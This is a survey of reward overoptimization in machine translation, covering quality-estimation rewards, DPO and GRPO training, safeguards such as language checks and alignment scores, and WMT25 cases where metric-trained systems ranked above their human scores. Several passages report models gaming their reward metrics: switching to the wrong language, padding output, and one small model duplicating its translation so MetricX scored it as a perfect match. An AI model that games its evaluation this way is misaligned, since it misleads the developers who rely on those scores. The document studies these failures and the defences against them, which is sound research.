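He, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Machine Translation with Human Feedback*, trained two models on reference-free scores. One was Llama-2-7B, a general language model trained mostly on English text. The other was NLLB-200-1.3B, a translation model for 200 languages. They first gave each model ordinary training on human translations, using 2 million sentence pairs for English with German and Chinese, or 200,000 for Ukrainian with English and Czech. From then on they used only source sentences, in a loop called RAFT (reward-ranked fine-tuning):

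1. The model samples eight translations for each of 1,024 source sentences.
2. A QE metric scores them, and the program keeps the best one for each source.
3. The model trains on the 1,024 winners as if they were human translations.
4. The loop starts again with new sentences, for 10 rounds with Llama and 20 with NLLB.

When models were trained on the version of COMET-QE that had itself been trained on direct assessments, their COMET-QE score rose throughout training. BLEURT fell in three of the four combinations of model and language group. In two of those three, it rose before it fell, so a developer with some references could have stopped training before the decline. In the worst case, NLLB with the Ukrainian pairs, BLEURT fell from the start.

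He and colleagues report test scores for the checkpoint (a saved version of the model) that did best on separate development data. In the worst case, even that checkpoint's average BLEURT score over four translation directions was 41.4, down from 59.4 before the loop, while its COMET score rose from 71.2 to 73.6.

The rise in COMET comes mainly from Czech to Ukrainian, where COMET went from 57.3 to 73.8 while BLEURT dropped from 43.4 to 30.1 and chrF from 25.7 to 10.3. He and colleagues read the outputs and found that many were in the wrong language. They suspect that COMET rose anyway because it is similar to COMET-QE. With COMET as the only check, the training would have looked successful.

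Their example of the fault is a short Chinese heading about drinking Red Label whisky, which they scored in three English or supposedly English versions:

| Translation | COMET-QE score |
|---|---|
| The rule of drinking Red Label Whisky: | 2.84 |
| The same heading, followed by five pieces of advice such as "Always drink responsibly" | 5.60 |
| So trinkt man Red-Label-Whisky: | 4.58 |

The first version is correct but a little stiff. The second adds the article that might follow such a heading, and the third is good German. Both errors were rare in the early and middle parts of training, then increased sharply.

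### Penalizing length and language errors

A simple program can detect both errors, so He and colleagues added a rule to the loop. It rejects a candidate if a language detector assigns it to the wrong language, or if the ratio of its length to the source's length falls outside a set range. The range covers the most common half of the length ratios in the human translations. This is strict, since half of the human translations would fail the test, but the loop has eight candidates to choose from, so discarding some good ones does little harm.

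The table gives average BLEURT scores for all three reward metrics. The third, UniTE-MUP, can work with or without a reference, and here it used only the source.

| Model and languages | Before the loop | COMET-QE (direct assessments) | With penalty | COMET-QE (MQM) | With penalty | UniTE-MUP | With penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, German and Chinese | 67.6 | 69.7 | 70.3 | 70.5 | 70.9 | 69.4 | 70.1 |
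| NLLB, German and Chinese | 61.2 | 61.7 | 63.1 | 68.9 | 69.4 | 61.0 | 60.5 |
| Llama, Ukrainian and Czech | 58.6 | 69.6 | 69.5 | 61.5 | 64.8 | 68.6 | 69.0 |
| NLLB, Ukrainian and Czech | 59.4 | 41.4 | 65.9 | 51.9 | 65.6 | 39.4 | 65.8 |

Training improved BLEURT in 8 of the 12 cases without the penalty and in 11 with it. The penalty turned all three collapses in the last row into gains of more than 6 points. It also slowed the growth of the metric's score, and in one case that score fell while BLEURT rose. Part of the growth without the penalty must therefore have come from the errors that the penalty excluded.

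The remaining failure is NLLB trained on UniTE-MUP for German and Chinese, where the penalty made the result slightly worse. He and colleagues suspect the cause is errors unrelated to length or language. The rule won't catch a hallucination, which is content with no basis in the source, when it has the right length and language. Language detectors are also unreliable for languages with very little text online.

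Professional translators compared the penalized Llama model's translations with those of the same model before the loop. They judged the new translations better or equally good in 92.5% of cases for English to Chinese and 87.3% for Chinese to English. Because these figures count ties, a model whose translations hadn't changed would have scored 100%. The figures show that the new translations were rarely worse (7.5% and 12.7% of cases), but not how often they were better. The translators didn't rate the unpenalized models, or any model for the Ukrainian pairs, where the automatic gains were largest.

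If the gains are real, they require little data. For the Ukrainian pairs, about 10,000 untranslated sentences improved Llama much more than continued training on up to 3 million sentence pairs collected from Wikipedia. He and colleagues suggest that the Wikipedia pairs were of poor quality.

### When a lower BLEU score is not a loss

Researchers trained translation systems on metrics before they used quality estimation (QE) scores as rewards. *RIVAL* (2025) recounts that they first used reinforcement learning in translation to train systems directly on scores like BLEU. Shu, Yoo and Ha (2021), in *Reward Optimization for Neural Machine Translation with Learned Metrics*, replaced BLEU with BLEURT, which still requires a reference for every training sentence.

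For each source, the system generates ten candidates by beam search, and BLEURT scores them against the reference. Training uses only the best candidate *y*⁺ and the worst *y*⁻, and reduces the loss

max(0, *m* − *s*(*y*⁺) + *s*(*y*⁻))

Here *s* is the translation system's own score for a candidate, and the margin *m* is proportional to the difference in BLEURT between the two candidates. The loss is zero when the system scores the better candidate higher by at least *m*. Shu and colleagues trained a second set of systems the same way, using a smoothed version of BLEU.

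| Into English from | BLEU before | After training on BLEU | After training on BLEURT | BLEURT before | After training on BLEURT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| German | 30.21 | 30.98 | 28.94 | 0.167 | 0.195 |
| Romanian | 34.11 | 34.47 | 34.17 | 0.069 | 0.077 |
| Russian | 34.20 | 35.11 | 33.07 | 0.086 | 0.155 |
| Japanese | 28.81 | 28.92 | 20.75 | 0.154 | 0.202 |

Training on BLEURT lowered BLEU in three of the four language pairs, by 8 points for Japanese. Shu and colleagues then had three crowd workers compare the translations of each sentence, using 50 sentences for each language except Romanian. Overall, the workers judged the BLEURT-trained system better than the original in adequacy (how well it conveys the meaning) for 24% of sentences and worse for 22%. In coverage (how much of the content it keeps), it was better for 23% and worse for 17%. In fluency, it was better and worse equally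 often, at 21% each.

Shu and colleagues conclude that BLEURT training tends to improve adequacy and coverage. But with about 150 sentences, chance could easily produce differences of this size. The BLEU-trained systems also beat the original ones in adequacy by a wider margin, 26% to 16%. Few of the workers knew the source language, so they mostly judged the translations against the reference, and their ratings are not independent of it as a bilingual reader's would be.

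For Japanese, BLEU fell by more than a quarter, yet workers judged the new system's translation more adequate for 26% of sentences and the old system's for 29%, and saw no difference in the rest. If quality had fallen as sharply as BLEU did, they should have preferred the old system far more often than the new one.

Shu and colleagues also read 40 translations for which BLEURT had risen sharply and BLEU had fallen. They judged 25 better than before, 10 about the same and 5 worse. In one translation, "modern scientific breakthroughs" had become "the latest scientific breakthroughs", where the reference had "recent scientific achievements". The new wording is closer to the reference in meaning but shares no more words with it. They also noticed that BLEURT scores could differ greatly between translations that were identical except for a rare surname. Longer training might exploit this fault.

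All these systems translated into English, and Yan and colleagues also had no trouble training on BLEURT in that direction. Better paraphrasing can cause a moderate drop in BLEU, but not a drop to zero like that of their English-to-German system, or chrF scores near 10 like those of He's failed model.

### Direct Quality Optimization

The best human evidence for training on a reference-free score comes from *Cross-lingual Human-Preference Alignment for Neural Machine Translation with Direct Quality Optimization*, by Uhlig, Wuebker and colleagues (2024). They took an Nvidia model that translates from English into 30 languages and trained it in five rounds on only five of them: Chinese, German, Hindi, Russian and Spanish.

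In each round, the model translates 8,000 English segments, each into one of the five languages. It samples 64 translations per segment and adds the greedy one, which makes 520,000 in all. CometKiwi scores them. The highest-scoring translation becomes the preferred one, *y*⁺, and the program draws the rejected one, *y*⁻, at random from those that score at least slightly lower. The model then trains on these pairs with direct preference optimization (DPO), which increases

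log σ(β log [π(*y*⁺)/π₀(*y*⁺)] − β log [π(*y*⁻)/π₀(*y*⁻)])

Here, π is the probability under the model in training, π₀ is the probability under the original model, and σ is the logistic function, which maps any number to the range from 0 to 1. Training rewards the model for making *y*⁺ more likely and *y*⁻ less likely than they were under the original model. Once the gap for a pair is wide, σ is close to 1, and widening it further barely improves the objective.

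BLEURT, COMET and CometKiwi rose for all 30 languages on the main test set. BLEU rose for all except Hindi, where it fell by 0.4. Professional translators then marked MQM errors in 100 segments each for Japanese and Lithuanian. The average error score fell from 6.26 to 5.22 for Japanese and from 6.40 to 5.03 for Lithuanian, both significant improvements.

Neither language was among the five used in training, so the improvement carried over to languages in which CometKiwi had never scored this model's output. It therefore can't simply be a quirk of the metric in those languages. But the translators didn't check the training languages, where optimization was most likely to have gone too far. The automatic scores show a possible small difference. The table shows average gains on the main test set, with the neural metrics multiplied by 100.

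| Metric | Five languages used in training | The other 25 |
|---|---|---|
| CometKiwi | 1.29 | 1.19 |
| COMET | 1.42 | 1.30 |
| BLEURT | 1.50 | 1.81 |
| BLEU | 0.84 | 1.17 |

CometKiwi and the closely related COMET rose slightly more in the trained languages than in the others, while the two less related metrics rose less. A second test set shows the same pattern. Mild overoptimization would produce this pattern, but so could differences between the languages in the two groups, and Hindi alone accounts for nearly all of the difference in BLEU.

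Uhlig and colleagues believe that the model could already translate better than it usually did. Latvian, for example, respells foreign names, so that George Clooney becomes *Džordžs Klūnijs*. The original model did this only occasionally, but after training on five other languages it did so almost every time. They argue that the model had learned both good and bad habits from web data, which includes the work of careless translators and other translation programs. In a related test, the same training made an English to German model fit its original data less well, raising its perplexity from 7.2 to 9.4, while its COMET scores improved.

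The method succeeded without a penalty for length or language, perhaps because comparing each pair with the original model kept the changes small. The sampling also excluded improbable tokens, which probably kept most wrong-language outputs out of the candidate lists. Uhlig and colleagues tested only CometKiwi as the reward, so the choice of metric may matter too.

### Rewards for summaries

In 2019, two years before they published QuestEval, Scialom and colleagues trained a summarization system with question-answering metrics as the reward. The metrics measured how well a question-answering model could answer questions about the article from the summary. They reported better human ratings and automatic scores than with ROUGE as the reward.

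The now-standard approach learns its reward from human choices. Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, lists summarization among the approach's early successes and describes three steps: train a model to follow instructions, train a reward model on human preferences, and optimize the first model against the second. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020) followed these steps to summarize Reddit posts. People compared pairs of summaries, and the reward model learned to predict their choices from the post and the summaries. The reward model needed no reference, so it counts as a reference-free metric here.

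To limit overoptimization, the researchers subtracted a penalty for drifting away from the starting model:

reward = *r*(*x*, *y*) − β log [π(*y* | *x*)/π₀(*y* | *x*)]

The penalty grows if the new model makes a summary much more probable than the old one did. The researchers varied β to optimize models to different degrees, and had people rate the summaries. A little optimization improved the summaries. With more, the reward model predicted further improvement, but people liked the summaries less and less. Gao and colleagues later found the same rise and fall with simulated raters.

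### Reinforcement learning since 2025

Most recent work in translation uses group relative policy optimization (GRPO). The model samples a group of translations of one source, often eight, and a reward function scores them. Each translation's *advantage* is its reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. Training makes translations with a positive advantage more probable and those with a negative advantage less probable. It often also includes a drift penalty like the one above.

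In *Mending the Holes*, Liu, Ouyang and colleagues (2026) applied GRPO to LLaMAX3-8B-Alpaca, a language model for more than 100 languages. They used MetricX-24 without references as the reward because they wanted to help languages with few human translations. They then added two safeguards. The first assigns the lowest possible reward to any output in the wrong language. The second is a word alignment score, computed by using a multilingual model to match source words with words of similar meaning in the translation. For *a* matches between *m* source words and *n* translation words, the score is the harmonic mean of precision (*a*/*n*), which falls when the translation adds content, and recall (*a*/*m*), which falls when it omits content.

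The table shows what each safeguard contributed. The last two columns cover translation from seven languages into about 100 others. spBLEU is BLEU calculated on pieces of words. In the xCOMET figures, outputs in the wrong language count as complete failures. The references averaged 62 tokens.

| Training | Wrong language | Average length | spBLEU | xCOMET |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7.7% | 83 tokens | 15.73 | 65.73 |
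| MetricX alone | 92.4% | 40 tokens | 1.47 | 0.01 |
| MetricX and language check | 4.0% | 79 tokens | 12.38 | 70.84 |
| MetricX, language check and alignment | 4.4% | 65 tokens | 18.11 | 70.25 |

When trained on MetricX alone, the model almost entirely stopped translating into the requested language, and GRPO's drift penalty didn't prevent this. The language check fixed the language problem, but spBLEU stayed below its starting value while xCOMET rose. Liu and colleagues attribute this to added content, although the untrained model's outputs were even longer. Both metrics improved only with the alignment score.

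In an early experiment, a much smaller model learned to exploit the input format of MetricX-24, which works with or without a reference and takes all the texts joined together as one input. The model wrote its translation twice, and the metric treated the second copy as a reference that the first matched perfectly. By the end of training, every output had this form. Larger models didn't learn to do this.

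People also compared the fully safeguarded model with the original in a blind test. They preferred the new translation in 42% of cases and the old one in 24% when translating from Azerbaijani to Portuguese, and in 51% and 10% from English to Kannada. These results are clearer than those of He and colleagues because they separate wins from ties.

References still contributed to this success, because Liu and colleagues used spBLEU to choose the weight of the alignment score. The spBLEU score was 12.9 without alignment, 19.7 at the chosen weight and 16.7 at the next higher one. Over the same range, xCOMET was highest at a small weight and then declined. Without references to calculate spBLEU, they might have chosen a worse weight.

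Other developers include a reference-based metric in the reward. In *Translation with Thought*, Ye, Fu and colleagues (2026) found that BLEU fell quickly when they rewarded only a neural metric such as CometKiwi or COMET. They report that the model had begun to paraphrase vaguely or copy words from the source. Adding BLEU to COMET in the reward made both scores rise. The combined reward requires a human translation for every training sentence, so it gives up the main advantage of a reference-free reward. They also report quality as the average of BLEU, COMET and CometKiwi. The first two make up the reward and the third is closely related to it, so their comparisons with other systems probably overstate the trained model's quality.

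When rewards are combined, the one that varies most within a group has the most influence on the advantages. *MO-GRPO* (2025) describes an English-to-Chinese translation task that combined BLEURT with TRank, a measure of how hard a text is to read. TRank varied more, so ordinary GRPO mostly optimized it, and the model produced text that wasn't Chinese. One remedy was a large penalty for such output. The other, MO-GRPO itself, was to rescale each reward by its variance before adding them.

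Google's translation models are trained on a broader mix of rewards. According to the *TranslateGemma Technical Report* (2026), these include MetricX-24 without references, a model that marks MQM errors, and a rater of how natural the text sounds. The last two mark individual passages, so training can discourage the faulty words without penalizing the whole translation. An earlier study, *Aligning Neural Machine Translation Models* (2023), combined methods instead of rewards. According to Uhlig and colleagues, its best results came from filtering the training data with a QE metric, training on QE rewards and then reranking the output.

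Not every paper checks its results with human evaluation. The *Hunyuan-MT Technical Report* (2025), on a Chinese translation model, says that xCOMET and CometKiwi can be unreliable for some kinds of text, so it adds human evaluation. *PEGRL* (Shen, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) uses two language models as judges instead. Its system writes a translation and then edits it, and the reward is CometKiwi plus either chrF++ or BLEU, with −1 for outputs that run on too long. Both judges preferred this system to one trained on the same reward without the editing step. That comparison can't reveal an inflated CometKiwi score, because both systems were trained to maximize CometKiwi.

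The table compares the trained model's scores with those of DeepSeek-V3.2, a much larger general model, for English to Turkish on WMT's 2024 test set.

| System | CometKiwi | xCOMET | chrF++ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B before training | 59.25 | 63.04 | 44.82 |
| Qwen3-8B after training | 68.14 | 73.51 | 48.04 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 68.13 | 77.84 | 56.21 |

Shen and colleagues correctly describe the trained model as closely matching DeepSeek on CometKiwi. But it trails DeepSeek by 4 points on xCOMET, which wasn't part of the reward, and by 8 points on chrF++. All three scores rose during training, so the translations very likely improved, though probably by less than the CometKiwi scores suggest.

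## Evidence from the yearly translation competitions

WMT's general translation task serves as an unplanned test similar to the training experiments, in which researchers optimized for a metric and then checked whether the output got worse. Teams translate the same new texts, and many use metrics to train their systems or choose their output. The organizers first rank the systems automatically and then have people rate the translations.

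The 2025 competition compared 60 systems. Participating teams submitted 36, and the organizers added the rest, which were language models and online services. Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues (2025), in *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task*, report that eleven teams used MBR decoding and nine used quality estimation. The organizers supplied CometKiwi scores for most of the recommended training data so that teams could filter it. People rated translations in 16 language pairs, using MQM for English-to-Korean and Japanese-to-Chinese and ESA for the other 14. Most raters were translators or linguists, but a paid crowd of bilingual speakers covered six of the languages.

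### How the automatic ranking worked

The automatic ranking, called AutoRank, combines five metrics. Two are language models, GPT-4.1 and Command A, which grade each translation without a reference using a prompt called GEMBA-ESA. Two are neural metrics that use a reference, MetricX-24-Hybrid-XL and XCOMET-XL. The fifth is the reference-free metric CometKiwi-XL. For each metric, the organizers convert a system's average score *x* to a common scale:

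*z* = (*x* − median) / (best score − 25th percentile)

AutoRank is the average of the five values, rescaled so that the best system gets 1 and the worst gets the number of systems. A system's AutoRank can therefore differ from its place in the ranking. For English to Russian, the second-place system had an AutoRank of 4.2 because the winner was so far ahead.

For English to Icelandic, four of the five metrics score Tencent's system Shy-hunyuan-MT above Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. On XCOMET-XL, for example, Tencent's system has a *z* of 0.61 and Gemini has 0.51. Only the GPT-4.1 judge scores Gemini higher, at 0.67 to 0.60. Tencent's system therefore gets the better AutoRank, 1.0 against Gemini's 1.8, but human raters later gave it 63.2 points out of 100 and Gemini 77.6.

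The organizers combined different kinds of metrics because they fail in different ways. But Kocmi, Avramidis and colleagues (2025) warned in *Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems* that this might not be enough. They noted that the ranking was probably biased toward reranked systems, and that trained metrics often agree with one another, so averaging them leaves their shared errors in place. They had included language-model judges partly to reduce the bias, but some teams had used one of these judges, GEMBA-ESA, as a reward in training.

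The organizers also used AutoRank to choose which systems people would rate, usually 18 per language pair. They first took the eight highest-ranked *constrained* systems, which have at most 20 billion parameters and openly released weights, and then filled the remaining places with the highest-ranked of the others. Human raters were therefore sure to check a system that the metrics overrated, but might never see one that the metrics underrated. The systems left out kept their automatic rank as their official result.

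### The system that came first almost everywhere

Shy-hunyuan-MT came first in the automatic ranking for 15 of the 16 pairs that people rated. Zheng, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Shy-hunyuan-MT at WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task*, describe how they built it from a language model with 7 billion parameters. After training it on translations, including some by larger models, they applied GRPO with this reward:

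reward = 0.2 × BLEU + 0.4 × XCOMET + 0.4 × DeepSeek

The last term is a score from the language model DeepSeek-V3. The trained model then writes five candidate translations for each source, and a second model, trained on the same reward, either picks one or writes a new one based on all five.

The *Hunyuan-MT Technical Report*, which covers Tencent's closely related public models, identifies the XCOMET version in the reward as XCOMET-XXL, a larger relative of the one in AutoRank. DeepSeek graded translations with prompts adapted from GEMBA, and Tencent also used CometKiwi to filter training data. Of AutoRank's five metrics, only MetricX has no close relative among those Tencent describes using. The developers had to add a repetition penalty because the models' output tended to become repetitive late in training.

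The table shows the human results for nine of the language pairs in which Tencent's system ranked first in the automatic evaluation. A rank such as 2–4 means that the human ratings don't clearly separate the system from the others in that range.

| Language pair | Human rank of Tencent's system | Its human score | Best machine score | Human reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English to Italian | 1–4 | 78.7 | 79.4 | none |
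| English to Russian | 2 | 80.2 | 83.4 | 70.5 |
| English to Czech | 2 | 87.1 | 88.7 | 84.5 |
| English to Chinese | 2–4 | 88.2 | 88.4 | 82.1 |
| Czech to German | 4–7 | 87.2 | 90.7 | 82.8 |
| English to Estonian | 5–6 | 70.3 | 78.8 | 83.1 |
| English to Icelandic | 5 | 63.2 | 77.6 | 87.5 |
| English to Japanese | 8–12 | 79.9 | 85.8 | 89.2 |
| English to Egyptian Arabic | 11–16 | 3.2 | 77.0 | 78.5 |

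The metrics ranked Tencent's system first in 15 of the 16 language pairs, but in the human evaluation its rank range included first place only for Italian and Korean. Gemini 2.5 Pro was in the top group in 14 pairs. The winner of any noisy ranking tends to do somewhat worse when judged again, but luck can't explain coming first in 15 pairs, so the metrics must have consistently overrated Tencent's system. Kocmi and colleagues suggest that this may be because Tencent used XCOMET-XXL and a GEMBA-style judge in training.

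The system that the metrics overrated was still good. It was in the winning group for 10 language pairs, more than any other constrained system. Human raters gave it a higher average score than GPT-4.1 in six pairs and a higher one than the human reference in seven. A system trained on this reward can therefore translate very well, at least into widely used languages.

English to Bhojpuri was the only pair in which Tencent's system didn't come first in the automatic ranking. The organizers didn't trust the neural metrics for Bhojpuri or Maasai, so they used only chrF++ for those languages. In Bhojpuri, the system ranked 21st of 35 by chrF++, and human raters placed it last of the 19 systems they saw, with 1.7 points. In Maasai, it ranked first by chrF++ and sixth with human raters, but even the best translation scored below 10.

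Tencent's September 2025 technical report states that its models ranked first in 30 of 31 language pairs. That was true of the automatic ranking, the only one available at the time.

### Which metrics were misled

AutoRank combines reference-based and reference-free metrics, so its failure doesn't show which kind caused the problem. The organizers also published each metric's scores separately. The table covers 12 of the 13 language pairs for which AutoRank used all five metrics, leaving out Japanese to Chinese. The last column shows how often a metric's top-ranked machine system was also the one human raters scored highest.

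| Metric | Uses the reference | Tencent's system first | Raters' favourite first |
|---|---|---|---|
| XCOMET-XL | yes | 12 | 1 |
| MetricX-24-Hybrid-XL | yes | 9, and tied in 1 | 1 |
| CometKiwi-XL | no | 5, and tied in 2 | 0 |
| Command A as judge | no | 4 | 4 |
| GPT-4.1 as judge | no | 0 | 8 |

The two reference-based metrics were the most favourable to Tencent's system, and the most accurate metric did not use a reference. For Icelandic, the GPT-4.1 judge ranked the top four machine systems in the same order as people did.

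Poor references can't be the main reason. For Estonian, Icelandic and Egyptian Arabic, human raters ranked the reference above every machine translation, yet both reference-based metrics still put Tencent's system first. How similar each metric was to the reward seems to have mattered more. XCOMET-XL is nearly the metric that Tencent optimized. MetricX wasn't part of the reward, but it is also trained on human ratings of translations and probably makes some of the same errors.

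The two language-model judges used the same prompt but gave quite different results. Command A ranked Tencent's system first for Estonian, Icelandic, Serbian and Chinese, although Tencent hadn't optimized it for the first three. GPT-4.1 made other errors, ranking Gemini first for Chinese, where people placed it between sixth and eleventh, and ranking itself first for Czech to German, slightly ahead of the system that people preferred. The table also doesn't show that optimizing for GPT-4.1's scores is safe, because Tencent trained on scores from a different model.

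Egyptian Arabic is the most extreme case. Kocmi and colleagues observed that systems tended to write Modern Standard Arabic instead of the Egyptian dialect. A quality estimation metric usually doesn't take the intended language variety as input, so it can't penalize this. XCOMET-XL and MetricX did have the reference, but they still scored Tencent's translations above GPT-4.1's, although people rated GPT-4.1's 77.0 and Tencent's 3.2. Because the dialect problem is specific to this case, the 74-point gap doesn't measure the effect of metric optimization in general.

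### Other systems that used metrics

*In2x at WMT25 Translation Task* (2025) describes a system that, according to the findings paper, used MBR decoding and combined several models. The paper claims first place in the unrestricted track. This claim fits the automatic ranking for English to Japanese, where In2x came second overall and first among the unconstrained systems, but human raters placed it between 9th and 16th. The table compares it with three other systems for that language pair. Higher is better on every metric except AutoRank.

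| System | CometKiwi-XL | XCOMET-XL | GPT-4.1 as judge | AutoRank | Human score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.672 | 0.550 | 91.2 | 2.5 | 85.8 |
| Algharb | 0.678 | 0.541 | 89.2 | 3.3 | 85.7 |
| Shy-hunyuan-MT | 0.687 | 0.592 | 89.6 | 1.0 | 79.9 |
| In2x | 0.711 | 0.575 | 86.3 | 2.3 | 77.8 |

CometKiwi-XL ranks these four systems in the reverse of the human order. In2x had the highest CometKiwi-XL score of all the systems entered for this language pair.

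Using a metric to choose translations doesn't always seem to inflate a system's automatic rank relative to its human one. Algharb also used MBR decoding and quality estimation, but it ranked higher with human evaluators than on AutoRank. For English to Chinese, it came first in the human evaluation with an AutoRank of 4.2.

These systems differ in size and training data, among other things, so comparing them can't isolate the effect of metrics. Command A allows a closer comparison, because the organizers tested the ordinary model and its developer, Cohere, entered a version called CommandA-WMT. Cohere tuned this version on preferences between translations, and it also used reasoning and MBR decoding. People rated both versions in seven language pairs for which AutoRank used neural metrics and judges. Lower AutoRank values are better, and for Korean the human scores are negative MQM error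 points.

| Language pair | AutoRank, ordinary | AutoRank, WMT version | Human score, ordinary | Human score, WMT version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English to Czech | 8.8 | 3.6 | 76.4 | 82.6 |
| English to Italian | 8.4 | 2.6 | 73.2 | 75.5 |
| English to Ukrainian | 7.4 | 3.9 | 84.0 | 86.3 |
| Czech to Ukrainian | 4.6 | 1.3 | 86.4 | 88.7 |
| English to Korean | 6.0 | 2.9 | −4.7 | −4.3 |
| Czech to German | 4.8 | 2.1 | 86.8 | 85.6 |
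| English to Egyptian Arabic | 8.6 | 4.1 | 74.0 | 34.6 |

AutoRank improved in all seven pairs and the human score in five. The small decline for Czech to German was statistically significant. In Egyptian Arabic, Cohere's changes seem to have pushed the model toward standard Arabic. Scores from four of the five metrics rose, while the GPT-4.1 judge's score fell from 80.0 to 75.4. Since Cohere changed several things at once, MBR decoding may not be responsible for either the gains or the losses. Still, the comparison shows that a system can rise several places in AutoRank whether its translations improve, get slightly worse or fail.

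### Human references and human raters

Human translations were in the top group in only 6 of the 15 language pairs that had them. In the other nine, a reference-based metric rewards similarity to a text that people rated below at least one machine translation. The largest gap in average scores was for English to Russian, where Gemini scored 83.4 and the reference 70.5. Kocmi and colleagues note that the references were professional translations but hadn't necessarily been edited as a published translation would be. They also suggest that the result may partly reflect the raters' taste in style and vocabulary.

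The human ratings may be unreliable too. For English to Serbian, a translation researcher checked the official annotations and found that raters had failed to flag nonexistent words and had marked correct passages as errors. The researcher then re-rated nine translations of 40 documents. On these documents, GPT-4.1 led Tencent's system by 93.8 to 86.4 in the official scores but trailed it by 82.8 to 85.8 in the new ones. Gemini scored highest in the new ratings, just above the human translation.

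That check used one rater and a small sample, but it suggests that differences of a few points between good systems are unreliable. The much larger gap for Icelandic is harder to dismiss.

### The competitions before and after

The same pattern appeared in 2024, when the Tower system swept the automatic ranking but not the human one. The organizers then used a wider set of metrics in AutoRank and changed how they combined them. In 2025, a different system, trained on different metrics, led the new ranking almost as completely.

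For the 2026 competition, WMT (2026) announced that it would no longer release preliminary automatic results and would have people rate all systems except obviously broken ones. It planned to use dynamic sampling to make this affordable, and it also planned a contrastive evaluation. The conference programme published by Machine Translate lists a findings paper subtitled "Contrastive Dynamic Human Evaluation at Scale". Tencent and In2x had announced victories based on automatic results before the human ratings arrived, which no team could do without a preliminary ranking.

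Teams still choose their output with automatic judges. In *UvA-MT's Participation in the WMT26 General Translation Shared Task*, Wu, Troshin and colleagues (2026) generate a pool of candidates for each source by asking a language model to refine its earlier attempts. Language models then compare the candidates in pairs, and the one with the most votes becomes the translation. On the 2025 test data, this worked clearly better than scoring each candidate separately and keeping the best. Because models still make the selection, a preference they share could decide the result.

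The 2026 references may make such preferences harder to detect. WMT planned to encourage translators to edit machine output, and to do without human references in many language pairs. Kim, Park and Kim (2026), in *FACET at WMT 2026 Automated Translation Quality Evaluation Task*, applied a reference-free language-model judge to that year's translations. Human translations made by editing machine output had an average rank of 1.3, the best of any entry, while those written from scratch averaged 13.3. The edited versions may be more polished, but the judge may also favour translations that stay close to the structure of the source, as edited machine output does, and penalize the freer choices of a translator working from scratch. Kim and colleagues point out that only human ratings can distinguish between the two explanations.
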